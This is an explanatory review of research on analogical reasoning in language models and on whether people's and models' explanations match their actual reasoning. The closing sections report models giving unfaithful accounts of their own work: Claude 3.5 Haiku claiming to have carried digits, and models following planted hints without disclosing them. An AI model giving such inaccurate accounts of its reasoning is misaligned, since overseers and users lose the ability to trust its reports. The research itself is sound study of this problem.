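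Lewis and Mitchell also returned to the stories. In one, a mule suspects that some pears are rotten and wants to find out, but can't reach them and is disappointed. In the analogous story, Cindy suspects that some records are bad and wants to buy them to find out, but can't afford them. In the non-analogous story, she wants the records, can't afford them, and then decides that they are probably boring. The events are much the same, but here her disappointment causes her low opinion of the records.

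GPT-4 chose correctly in all 18 problems when the analogous story came first and in 13 of the 18 when it came second. People got 78 percent right in either order. The analogous stories also tended to follow their sources sentence by sentence, so Lewis and Mitchell paraphrased them. GPT-4's accuracy then fell from 86 to 72 percent and people's from 78 to 70 percent. Eighteen stories are too few to show that paraphrasing lowered GPT-4's accuracy more than people's, and GPT-4 still did about as well as people on the paraphrased stories.

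### Counting letters or missing the relation

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) responded to Hodel and West and an earlier version of Lewis and Mitchell's work in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that a shuffled alphabet forces a solver to convert letters into positions, such as working out that k is fourth and w fifth. Language models of the time were bad at counting the items in a list, so they might fail even if they could reason by analogy.

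In a test of this, GPT-4 could write and run computer code. Without being told to, it used the code to look up positions in the shuffled alphabet. Its accuracy was then not significantly different from people's, and much higher than without code. Nearly half of its remaining errors followed another valid rule. For instance, if *abcwe* changes to *abcde*, the intended rule is to repair the sequence, but "change the fourth letter to d" fits just as well.

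There were fewer failures, but GPT-4 with code still made 50 errors in 120 problems, according to Webb and colleagues. It got 67 percent right when the step was one letter and 50 percent when it was two. None of its 20 answers to the sequence-repair problems matched the intended one, though 16 followed another valid rule.

The two conditions also differed in ways other than running code. Without code, the researchers told GPT-4 to give only the answer, whereas with code it could write out its reasoning at length, and they asked again whenever it declined to answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from reasoning in steps. A third condition, with written reasoning but no code, would have separated the effect of reasoning from that of code. The best evidence that counting mattered comes from ten problems in which GPT-4 had to extend a sequence by a two-letter step. It got nine wrong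 after guessing the size of the step and the other right after measuring it with code.

Lewis and Mitchell replied that a solver can see that w comes next without knowing that k is fourth. They had asked the models directly for the letter after or before a given one in each altered alphabet. For letters out of their usual places, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous letter 97 percent of the time. Their objection is strong when the step is one letter, but weaker against Hodel and West's problems, in which the solver has to notice a step of two.

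But Lewis and Mitchell's check is also incomplete, because the question "What is the next letter after k?" states the relation. In the analogy, the solver sees only k turn into w and must find the relation before applying it. Lee and colleagues found that models can fail at either stage when they complete word analogies. GPT-4 may have been able to look up the next letter when asked but failed to recognise that the example called for it. That would be a failure of analogy rather than counting, but neither side's experiments isolate it.

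The tests that allowed only a bare answer are more informative about the geometric account. A model that must answer at once has to find and apply the relation in its activations, whereas a model that writes code does much of the work in text and in another program. The early failures are therefore evidence that the latent spaces of GPT-3 and GPT-4 did not contain a fully general representation of "next", which is consistent with the absence of vectors for "previous" and "next" in Llama 3.1. A model could still solve many of the problems by using code instead.

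"Human level" is also not a fixed standard. Lewis and Mitchell's participants did better on the basic problems than the students in the first study, though GPT-3 did not change between the two studies. Hodel and West add that adults would beat children on these tests, but nobody would conclude from this that children can't reason by analogy.

### Words mapped to symbols

Letter-string problems draw on little of what a model knows about the world, so Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) paired words with symbols in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*. In one problem, "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C, and the solver must find the symbols for "oval". A square is a special kind of rectangle, just as a circle is a special kind of oval, so the answer is c c. The team gave the problems to 132 people, mostly students, and to several models, of which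 GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 405B did best.

None of these three models did significantly worse than people on the standard version. When the researchers reordered the lines, people did as well as before, but all three models did significantly worse. A structural alignment pairs "square" with "circle" wherever the words appear, so the models must have relied partly on the layout. Adding an irrelevant line, such as "pillow" with its own string, lowered the performance of people and models about equally.

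Another version replaced the meaningful words with unrelated ones, such as "banana", "fireplace", "bean" and "plug". The symbols alone were enough to work out the answer, and GPT-4 did so about 90 percent of the time when it saw no words. With the unrelated words, GPT-4 scored about 60 points lower than on the standard version, while people scored about 15 points lower. The figure for people is rough because only eight took this version. People were more easily misled when only the last word was out of place, as when "lime" followed the three shapes. They then scored about 50 points lower than with symbols alone.

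In a second set of problems, the solver had to work out which properties of a word matter. For example, "horse" goes with four asterisks, "ant" with six exclamation marks and "chicken" with two exclamation marks. The number of symbols is the number of legs and the kind of symbol depends on whether the animal is a mammal, so "human" should get two asterisks. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* reports that Claude 3 did at least as well as people on all four versions of the task, and better than them where two properties mattered at once. The other two models fell short of people.

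Nobody had told the models to treat a horse only as a four-legged mammal. Copycat had to make similar redescriptions, but it worked only with letter strings. These results are the best evidence from this period that a model could choose a description to suit the analogy, although the models' sensitivity to the order of the lines suggests that they did so differently from people.

### Near and far, one step at a time

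Far analogies are harder than near ones for both people and language models. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Step-by-step analogical reasoning in humans and neural networks* that this is because the words of a far analogy seldom occur together. They trained a small transformer on analogies between tokens that each had a hidden position on a five-by-five grid. An analogy was valid if its four tokens formed a parallelogram on the grid. The researchers also split the tokens into two groups and controlled how often an analogy crossed from one group to the other.

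When fewer than one analogy in a thousand linked the two groups, the network solved new analogies within each group but struggled with those between groups. It had learned the geometry of each group but could not carry a relation from one to the other. It succeeded when it wrote a token for the relation before answering. The token stands for the same step in both groups, so it could make up for the missing alignment in latent space. However, the network had practised writing and applying these tokens, so this was easier than inventing a label for a new relation.

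Results for pretrained models were less clear. On 60 word analogies, five Llama models all did better on near ones, such as "murder is to crime as gun is to weapon", than on far ones, such as "caffeine is to drug as rose is to flower". Asking them to reason step by step tended to help with far analogies, but the size of the effect varied and Llama 2 70B did worse.

Russin and colleagues then gave people and models pairs of analogies mixed together. The first panel might contain "library" and "story", the second "book" and "building", and the third "stable" and "layer". The answer is "horse" and "cake", because a library holds books as a stable holds horses, and a story is part of a building as a layer is part of a cake. The wrong pairing is tempting because "library" is close in meaning to "building", and "story" to "book". People were slower and less accurate when similarity of meaning pointed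 to the wrong pairs, and the better models were also less accurate.

Participants who could use their keyboard to mark or isolate one analogy at a time took longer than the others but were no more accurate overall. Among them, those who spent more time on the correct pairing did better, perhaps because the extra time helped or because they had already seen which pairing was correct. Llama models did worse when the researchers asked them to write out both pairings before answering. These results suggest that working in steps helps only if the steps follow the right relation.

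### Newer models

All of these comparisons used models released between 2022 and 2024. GPT-3 was already out of service when Lewis and Mitchell tested the matrices, and the scores from that period don't show what current models can do.

The argument about counting is now dated. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that six models counted letters correctly 80.3 percent of the time when they answered at once and 99.3 percent when they reasoned at length first. Two Claude models made no mistakes in either condition. The test had only five items, and counting letters differs from finding a letter's place in a shuffled list. Still, these results make it harder to blame counting if models like these fail on a shuffled alphabet.

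Small models still have trouble with the ordinary alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested a Gemma model and Qwen 3-4B on three-letter strings. After two examples, both had largely mastered moving the last letter forward. Moving the first letter back, as when *bcd* changes to *acd*, was harder. The Gemma model got that letter right only 23.6 percent of the time, although it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly. The two tasks should be about equally hard if the models treated "previous" as the reverse of "next", so they seem, like people, to have learned the alphabet mainly in the forward direction.

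The models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2026 matched people on word analogies, but the small open models in Lee and colleagues' 2025 study had trouble with far analogies between stories.

### What ARC scores leave open

The best-known tests of abstraction on new material are the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which the ARC Prize Foundation runs. ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2 are visual puzzles similar to letter-string puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and must apply the same change to another grid. ARC-AGI-3 puts the solver in small game-like environments without instructions, where it has to discover the rules by acting.

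Scores have risen quickly. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored about half a percent, although people could solve every environment. In July, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's model of that name had scored 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3. In September, it reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's model had scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes observations to the model and records what has happened. With another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing that record, the model scored 99.9 percent on the same day.

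The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 percent resembles the gap between GPT-4's results with and without code. In both cases the model's weights are the same, so the difference comes from the support around the model. A high score may therefore reflect a good record of past moves as well as an abstract grasp of the rules, and a model with a low score may grasp the rules but be unable to apply them.

Even with the support held constant, a right answer seldom shows which rule produced it. "Move the last letter on by one" and "move the third letter on by one" both turn *pqr* into *pqs*. They give different answers only with a longer string such as *ijkl*, which the first rule turns into *ijkm* and the second into *ijll*. Similarly, if the largest shape in every example grid is also the leftmost, a solver who recolours the leftmost shape will score as well as one who looks for the largest, until a grid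 has its largest shape somewhere else.

A researcher who suspects a particular shortcut can build such a grid, as Lewis and Mitchell did when they moved the blank in the matrices. But nobody can anticipate every rule a model might use. Researchers have also asked models to state their rules, for example on a related set of puzzles called ConceptARC, but this helps only if the model actually used the stated rule to produce its answer.

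## What people can report about their own reasoning

People, like language models, may name a rule they did not use when they explain how they solved a puzzle. Psychologists can check for this by giving a clue to only some people. If those people do better than the rest, the clue must have helped at least some of them, and the psychologists can see whether anyone says so.

### The fortress and the tumour

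The psychologist Karl Duncker devised a problem in which a doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue in their path. Webb and colleagues later gave this problem to GPT-3. Only 2 of Duncker's 42 participants thought of aiming several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, and both had been prompted.

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave people a story to read before asking them how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress, but the roads to it are mined so that small groups can pass and a large force can't. He sends small groups down different roads to arrive together. The fortress corresponds to the tumour and the army to the rays. When the researchers told people to use the story as a hint, 76 percent found at least part of the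 solution, compared with 8 percent of people who had read no story.

Far fewer people solved the problem when they had to notice the connection themselves. In another experiment, people memorised the fortress story along with two irrelevant ones, supposedly for a memory test, and then received the tumour problem. When told that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 people solved it, compared with three of the 15 who got no hint. Both groups remembered the story equally well, so most people without the hint had the solution in memory but failed to see that it was relevant. Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that a hint helped.

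The reports of the 15 people who were given no hint matched their behavior rather poorly. Three said they had used the stories, but only one of them solved the problem. One of the other two wrote that the fortress story showed an unusual way to attack a problem, which is true but not much help in solving the medical problem. Two more people gave part of the solution and said using the stories had not occurred to them. They may have been right, since about one person in twelve finds the solution without any story.

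People's reports matched their results better when they had memorised only the fortress story. Seven of 17 people solved the problem without a hint, and six of the seven said they had used the story. Gick and Holyoak warn that such answers may come from hindsight. Someone who thinks of converging rays and only then remembers the general could sincerely believe they remembered the general first.

### Help that people do not mention

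Schunn and Dunbar (1996) gave 80 students at McGill University two problems on consecutive days. In the first, half of the students learned that an enzyme keeps a virus dormant by inhibiting it, while the others worked on versions without inhibition. In the second, all of them had to discover how certain genes control the production of an enzyme in bacteria, and the answer again involved inhibition. Among the students who had already learned about inhibition, 41 percent solved the second problem, compared with 21 percent of the others.

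The students said aloud what they were thinking as they worked. Nobody in the groups that had learned about inhibition mentioned the virus. Schunn and Dunbar conclude that the first problem had primed the concept of inhibition, making it come to mind more easily without reminding the students where they had last used it.

Their questionnaire complicates this conclusion, because 37 percent of all the students said afterwards that they had thought about the previous day's experiment at some point. Those who could say when all named the introduction to the second problem, which may be why the recordings contain no trace of these thoughts. The difference between 41 and 21 percent is also only of borderline statistical significance. Still, people who believed the first problem had helped were no more likely to have solved the second, so their beliefs were a poor guide to its influence.

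A single concept can be primed without an analogy, so to test for analogy, psychologists at Northwestern University wrote pairs of stories with the same structure and left a detail out of the later one. In the earlier story of one pair, a wealthy widow dies in suspicious circumstances. Some students read that her niece flew in when she heard the news, and others read that the niece was already in the city and left. In the later story, a rich man dies and his nephew flies to Rio de Janeiro, but the students aren't told whether he is going to the funeral or running away.

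The researchers then asked the students what the later story had stated. The students wrongly accepted the version that matched the earlier story 72.5 percent of the time, and the other version 25 percent of the time. In a second experiment, the earlier story contained both possible facts, but only one played the role that the later story had left open. Students accepted that fact 58 percent of the time and the other 31 percent, although the earlier story mentioned the other fact three times and the matching one once. Simple priming should have favoured the repeated fact, so the students seem to have aligned the two stories and filled the gap in the later one with the corresponding fact from the earlier one.

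In the first of these experiments, 90 percent of the students had noticed similarities between stories, yet 80 percent said that each story was completely understandable on its own. They had noticed the resemblance, but apparently not the earlier story's effect on them. However, the question asked whether they had found themselves "referring to previous stories", so a student who had never done so deliberately could honestly have said no. Other researchers later found that people who recognised an analogy between two tasks did better overall, but were no more likely to carry the right strategy from one to the other.

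### Two cords and a decoy

The best-known case of people not noticing that they were helped is an older experiment that didn't involve analogy. In 1931, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The room contained poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords, and most people soon found an easy solution, such as lengthening one cord. Maier then kept asking for other solutions until they were stuck.

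After a few minutes, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, people typically tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum, and caught it while holding the other cord. When Maier asked where the idea had come from, they said that it had just dawned on them or that it was the only thing left. A psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. He may well have had that image, but it does not explain why the idea came to him so soon after Maier touched the cord.

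With persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of the participants mentioned the swinging cord. They may have picked the most plausible event in the room and happened to be right. When Maier showed some people a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord, before giving them the useful one, all of them said that the twirling had helped and the swinging had not. Gick and Holyoak point out that people were more likely to report the hint when they reached the solution in stages, which gave them more to remember than a solution that came all at once.

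### The case against inner access

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) uses Maier's experiment and many others to argue that people have little or no introspective access to their higher mental processes. Introspection here means a report about something in the mind that comes from that thing itself rather than from outside evidence.

1. People often overlook or deny a factor that influenced them, and credit one that had no influence.
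2. The causes that they do name are ones that seem plausible.
3. Observers who only hear about the situation name the same causes.
4. Observers have no access to anyone else's mind, so they must be using general ideas about what causes what.
5. People who explain their own behaviour probably use the same ideas.

Nisbett and Wilson apply this to correct reports too. If someone says that a loud noise woke them, they are probably right, but anyone else who knew about the noise would probably be right about the cause too. On this view, a report is accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and inaccurate otherwise.

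Most of the evidence for the first premise comes from experiments in which researchers varied one thing and measured its effect. The table lists some of Nisbett and Wilson's own experiments.

| What varied | Measured effect | What people said |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising word pairs, such as "ocean-moon", before naming a detergent | doubled the target answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average | almost nobody mentioned the pairs unprompted |
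| Position among four identical pairs of stockings | people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one | nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it mattered |
| A description of a baby's messy crib in an extract from a novel | none on the extract's emotional impact | 86% of those who read the description said it increased the impact |
| A power saw outside the room during a film | none on ratings of the film | 55% said the noise lowered at least one rating |
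| A blurred picture during the film | none on ratings of the film | 27% said the blur lowered at least one rating |

The blurred film was the only case in which most people were right about what had influenced them. When the researchers asked shoppers whether the position of the stockings had affected their choice, the shoppers looked worried, as if they had misunderstood the question or were talking to a madman.

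In an earlier experiment by Nisbett and Schachter, some people took a dummy pill before a series of electric shocks. The researchers told them the pill would cause a pounding heart and trembling hands, which shocks also cause. These people put up with four times as much current as the others, presumably because they blamed the pill for what they felt. Only 3 of 12 reported thinking this. A typical explanation was that the person had built radios as a boy and perhaps got used to shocks. When the experimenter described the theory, participants usually found it interesting and thought it probably applied to other people.

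Latané and Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. Participants denied that the others had influenced them, however the researchers asked. The observers of the third premise were separate groups who only heard the experiments described, and they also predicted no effect. In the experiment with the novel, people who had not read the passage about the messy crib predicted almost exactly the effect that readers wrongly reported.

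This agreement is good evidence that people could have produced their reports without looking inward, but weaker evidence that they did, because it concerns group averages. If half of a group likes a film for its music and half for its plot, observers might guess those proportions correctly without knowing any particular person's reason. A person who could say which half they belonged to would know something the observers did not.

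### Explaining somebody else's choice

In most of these experiments, a stated reason might still have been partly right. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a way to collect explanations of choices that people had not made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In 3 of the 15 pairs, he used sleight of hand to give the participant the other photograph.

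People noticed about 13 percent of the swaps at the time. The figure rose to about a quarter when the researchers included everyone who later said something had seemed wrong. The rest explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. One participant mentioned liking earrings, although the woman they had originally chosen wore none. Psychologists call such sincere but false accounts of one's own reasons confabulation.

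The explanations for swapped faces were about as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices, so a listener could not have used these qualities to tell them apart. Some reasons, such as a friendly smile, may have fitted both faces, and a quick choice between two strangers may leave little to remember. This effect, which the researchers called choice blindness, shows that people can give a normal-sounding explanation without remembering the choice, but not that they do so every time they explain a choice they really made.

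People also misremember opinions they held before an experiment. Nisbett and Wilson describe a study by Goethals and Reckman, who recorded high-school students' views on busing children to integrate schools. A week or two later, a student working for the researchers argued against each group's position in a discussion. Most supporters of busing turned against it. They then recalled having opposed it all along, although they knew the researchers had their original answers, and no student in the study said the discussion had changed their mind.

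### Could anyone have known?

Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson's test was unfair. The effect of a stocking's position appears across many shoppers' choices, but each shopper made only one choice. She might notice that she had settled on the last pair she looked at, but she could not discover by introspection which pair she would have chosen if they had been in a different order.

Suppose, in line with the figures for detergents, that 100 people memorise word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and 20 of them then name "Tide" when asked for a detergent. About 10 would have named it without the pairs. So roughly half of the 20 would have said "Tide" anyway, and any of them who explain their answer by saying "my mother uses Tide" may be right. The researchers can estimate how many people the words influenced, but they cannot tell which ones.

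Nisbett and Wilson compared the number of people who reported an influence with the estimated number who were influenced. Across the eight target words, the number who reported an influence ranged from 0 to 244 percent of the estimate. People sometimes reported far too much influence and sometimes none at all, which is hard to explain if they could detect it. But they were answering a direct question, and some may have been guessing what the experimenter wanted to hear.

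The critics also complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, so a defender of their claim can always say that a correct report came from a person's theory that happened to be right, or that it describes the result of a process and not the process itself. When the critics reanalysed one of Nisbett's related experiments, they found clear evidence that people did have access to their mental processes. They suggested that researchers should ask under what conditions people have access instead of whether they have it at all.

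Nisbett and Wilson had conceded some of this. They admitted that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that another cause may often have mattered more than the one they varied. They had also chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. They said their results did not prove that accurate reports are impossible. To prove that, researchers would have to interrupt people in the middle of a process, or coach them in how to observe it.

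### Thinking aloud

*Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* (Hurlburt, 1990) treats the argument between Nisbett and Wilson and their opponents, K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, as typical of the polarised debate about introspection. Ericsson and Simon held that verbal reports can be good data if researchers ask people to say what they are thinking while they work, without stopping to explain it. People then report what is in working memory, the small amount of information they are holding in mind at that moment.

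Someone who multiplies 24 by 17 aloud might say "240, then seven 24s, 168, so 408". Those numbers are steps in the calculation, and a listener can check that they lead to the answer. But the person cannot say how they got 28 from seven times four, because the answer simply appeared. Similarly, people can give their mother's maiden name at once but cannot explain how they recalled it.

Most of Nisbett and Wilson's questions asked people, after the event, for a cause they may never have held in mind. Their evidence therefore does not count against thinking aloud, and they disagree with Ericsson and Simon less than the titles of the two pairs' papers suggest. Even so, a report made during a task can leave out something important. The McGill students were thinking aloud by Ericsson and Simon's method when they failed to mention the virus. If priming did help them, it changed which ideas reached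 working memory without appearing there itself.

Reports given after a task are less reliable even when nobody asks people what caused their behavior. When researchers compared several ways of collecting reports, the retrospective ones involved substantial forgetting or invention in every task. They concluded that the validity of a report has to be tested empirically, because a theory about working memory is not enough to guarantee it.

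### Guided interviews and weights

In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues tried the coaching that Nisbett and Wilson had not tested. They repeated Johansson and Hall's experiment with swapped photographs, but for some choices a trained interviewer helped people recall the moment of choosing and describe what they had done. With this help, people detected 80 percent of the swaps. Most people therefore remember more about their choices than Johansson and Hall's results might suggest, but they need help to recall it.

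This is strong evidence about memory and weaker evidence about reasons. A person can detect a swap just by remembering which face they chose, and a long conversation about the choice probably helps them remember. They can be certain they chose the woman with short hair and still be wrong about why. To test whether people know their reasons, a researcher would have to change something that affects the choice, such as the lighting in one photograph, and see whether guided interviews make people more likely to name it.

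Adam Morris and colleagues tested people's reports of their reasons more directly, by asking them how much weight they gave to different attributes when choosing between options. Suppose a woman compares many pairs of flats that differ in rent and travel time. If she regularly pays £100 more a month to save ten minutes but refuses to pay £150, she values those ten minutes at between £100 and £150 a month. A researcher can estimate this weight from her choices alone and compare it with the one she reports. Morris and colleagues found that people could report their weights.

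This is a fairer test than the stockings, because each person makes many choices and the researcher compares the report with that person's own behaviour. Shared theories are also not enough to produce an accurate report. Everyone knows that tenants care about rent and travel, but an observer couldn't tell from that how much this tenant would pay to save ten minutes of travel. She might still have worked it out without introspection, by remembering that she kept choosing the nearer flat. An observer who had watched all her choices could do the same.

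### Which reports to trust

People report their reasoning most dependably when they describe, during a task, the steps they are holding in mind, such as the 240 and the 168 in the multiplication. Their reports of how much weight they give each attribute also deserve some trust when they deliberately weigh a few clear attributes and have made enough choices for a researcher to compare with the reports. For many purposes, it matters less whether people know these weights by introspection or infer them from their past choices.

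People's reports about their own reasoning are least trustworthy when they deny that something influenced them. A person who says that the position of the stockings or the presence of bystanders made no difference has usually not seen what they would have done otherwise. Explanations given after the event are more trustworthy when they include details that a stranger would not guess, but the swapped photographs show that a person's confidence does not make an explanation more reliable.

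If someone solves a problem without mentioning an earlier, analogous case, that is poor evidence that the case played no part. A solver's claim to have used the case is stronger evidence if they can say which parts of it correspond to which parts of the problem. For example, a solver who says that the army stands for the rays has at least made the mapping, though perhaps only after finding the answer.

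Researchers can test whether a story guides people's solutions by changing the story. Gick and Holyoak gave ten people a version in which the general finds one road without mines and sends his whole army down it. Seven of them proposed sending strong rays through an open passage such as the oesophagus, compared with 20 percent of everyone else in the experiment. This comparison shows that the story influenced people's solutions without relying on their own accounts of its influence.

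## Whether models' explanations match their reasoning

A language model will explain almost any answer on request, and the explanation usually sounds sensible. An explanation is plausible if readers find it convincing. It is predictive if it helps them anticipate what the model will do with similar inputs. It is faithful if it names the factors that produced the answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning of the underlying model".

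Suppose a model always recolours the leftmost shape in each grid of a puzzle, and that shape has so far also been the largest. The explanation that it picked "the shape that stands out" is plausible but gives the reader little help in predicting its choice in the next grid. The explanation that it picked the largest shape lets the reader predict correctly, as long as the largest shape is still leftmost. This second explanation is predictive but not faithful, because the model never compared sizes.

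### Carrying the one

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the opposite of "small", also examined how the model adds 36 and 59. According to TechSpot, the model used two processes in parallel. One worked with rough sizes, such as "40ish and 60ish", and arrived at about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer must end in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

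When asked how it had added two numbers, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the method taught in school. *Sabrina Hossenfelder looks at Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2025) quotes its reply, in which it claimed to have added 6 and 9 to get 15 and "carried the 1". The explanation is partly right, because the model did use the last digits. But it got the tens digit by estimating the whole sum, not by carrying.

The two methods give the same answer whenever the estimate is within five of the correct sum, but they can produce different errors. A person who forgets to carry gets 85 instead of 95. A model whose estimate is too high, say 101, gets 105, which a person would get only by carrying a 2.

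The model probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, which describe carrying. It learned to do the addition itself separately, by predicting answers. People may also be unable to say how they got 28 from seven times four, but they seldom describe a method they did not use.

This case shows that a model's explanation can be unfaithful, but not how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation in a "replacement model" that imitates the original model with more interpretable parts, and tested their hypotheses by changing features in the original model. They got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are ones where the method worked.

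In another of their examples, the obvious explanation would be mostly faithful. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When the researchers replaced its features for Texas with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". So if the model explained that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, it would be naming a step it used, although the researchers also found a shortcut operating alongside that step. A reader could not tell from the wording that this explanation was more faithful than the one about carrying.

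### Rules and grids

ConceptARC tests analogy-making more directly than addition does. Its grid puzzles resemble those of ARC-AGI-1, but each is about a simple concept, such as "inside and outside". In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave 480 of these tasks to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for both the rule and the finished grid.

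The team then sorted the rules by hand. An intended rule captures the concept that the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the examples but misses that concept, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit the examples. In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude's rule matched this. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the arbitrary number that represents each colour in the text version of the puzzles, and remove the first two. This rule fitted the examples by coincidence and led to a wrong grid.

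The table gives results for models that could use Python, along with results for people from an earlier study.

| | Right grids | Right grids with an unintended or incorrect rule | Wrong grids with the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 27.2% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 27.6% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 18.6% | 29.6% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 30.0% | 27.6% |
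| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 21.5% | 20.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 39.4% | 11.2% |
| People, images | 73% | 7.3% | not recorded |

When given the grids as text, o3 got slightly more of them right than people did, but a much larger share of its correct grids came with a rule that missed the intended pattern. That share is slightly understated for people, because 19 percent of their rules for correct grids were missing or unclear. Excluding those rules raises it to about 9 percent. People also saw the grids as pictures, so they could not have used the numeric colour codes, and nobody has tested whether they would if they saw the numbers.

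With images, the models often found the right rule but could not apply it. The intended rule appeared in 40 percent of o3's responses and 23.5 percent of Gemini's, but the grid was wrong in about half of those o3 responses and four-fifths of those Gemini responses. Many of these grids had the wrong dimensions or an object slightly out of place. With text, some of Claude's answers failed only because of their format. Accepting these correct grids would have raised its score from 55.0 to 59.2 percent.

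A model's explanation can be faithful even when the rule it describes is not the intended one. A model that reports sorting shapes by colour code may have done exactly that. If it gave only the explanations readers expect, it would be unlikely to report such a rule, so in this respect the ConceptARC rules seem more trustworthy than the explanation about carrying the one.

Beger and colleagues also checked whether each rule described the grid that came with it, and it did in 92 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the model and the type of input. They take this as evidence that the rules are reasonable proxies for the models' reasoning. But the models had to write the rule before the grid, so a model could have solved the puzzle some other way and then used its written rule to produce the grid. And when the researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the tasks, its three rules fell into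 the same category in only about 55 percent of cases, so a stated rule may describe one run of the model but not the next.

More test grids per puzzle would help show whether a model used the rule it stated or a different one. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, made 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 percent of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24 percent of the puzzles. If a model either had the whole rule for a puzzle or lacked it completely, its two percentages would be the same. A single correct grid is therefore weak evidence that a model used any particular rule, including the one it states.

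Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models' internal representations of the puzzles clustered mainly by operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, and less by concepts such as "inside and outside". If a model's explanation is that it recoloured the objects inside a frame, the clusters support "recoloured" better than "inside". This is a reason to test the "inside" part of the explanation, but it doesn't refute it, because a model could represent "inside" in a way that does not produce clusters.

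### Hints that models do not mention

Researchers can be more certain about what influenced an answer if they introduced the influence themselves, as Nisbett and Wilson did when they varied what people saw or heard. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added cues to language models' prompts, such as worked examples in which the right option was always "A". The models often followed the cue but gave other reasons for their answers.

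Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When the models used a hint, it appeared in their written reasoning an average of 25 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek's R1. Like a short justification, this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer.

A disclosure rate is the share of switches to a hinted answer in which the model mentions the hint. If 100 questions each contain a hint towards a wrong answer, and the model switches to the hinted answer on 40 of them and mentions the hint in 10 of those, the rate is 25 percent. But a model can give different answers to the same prompt, so some of the 40 switches might have happened without the hint. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore warns against judging faithfulness from a single run. Researchers can run a model many times with and without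 the hint, whereas Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers each chose only once.

Newer models seldom fall for such cues, which makes the test less informative. If only two of the 100 answers switch, the disclosure rate depends on two cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this a vanishing signal. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company says it has no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning is faithful. Even if a model resists planted hints, its explanations may still omit other influences on its answers.

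Researchers can test a model's explanations without misleading it by asking which change to the input would reverse its answer, then making that change and checking whether the answer reverses. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used checks of this kind and found that the results depended heavily on the model and the dataset. A good result for one model on one task therefore gives little reason to trust its explanations on other tasks.

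### Relief from a tool that does nothing

Models also describe their own states, for example as "uncertain" or "frustrated". *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested such reports in GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The models had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission with a new demand. Whenever a model used a tool, it also had to rate its state from 1 ("at ease") to 7 ("maximum distress").

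In some runs, the models had a tool whose description said it reset their processing and recommended it for "elevated processing strain". The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete. In other runs, they had a tool that reported the system's status. Ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after models used the reset tool, but by no more than 0.57 points in any model after the status tool. The reset tool's description was enough to produce the drop, even when its message was neutral.

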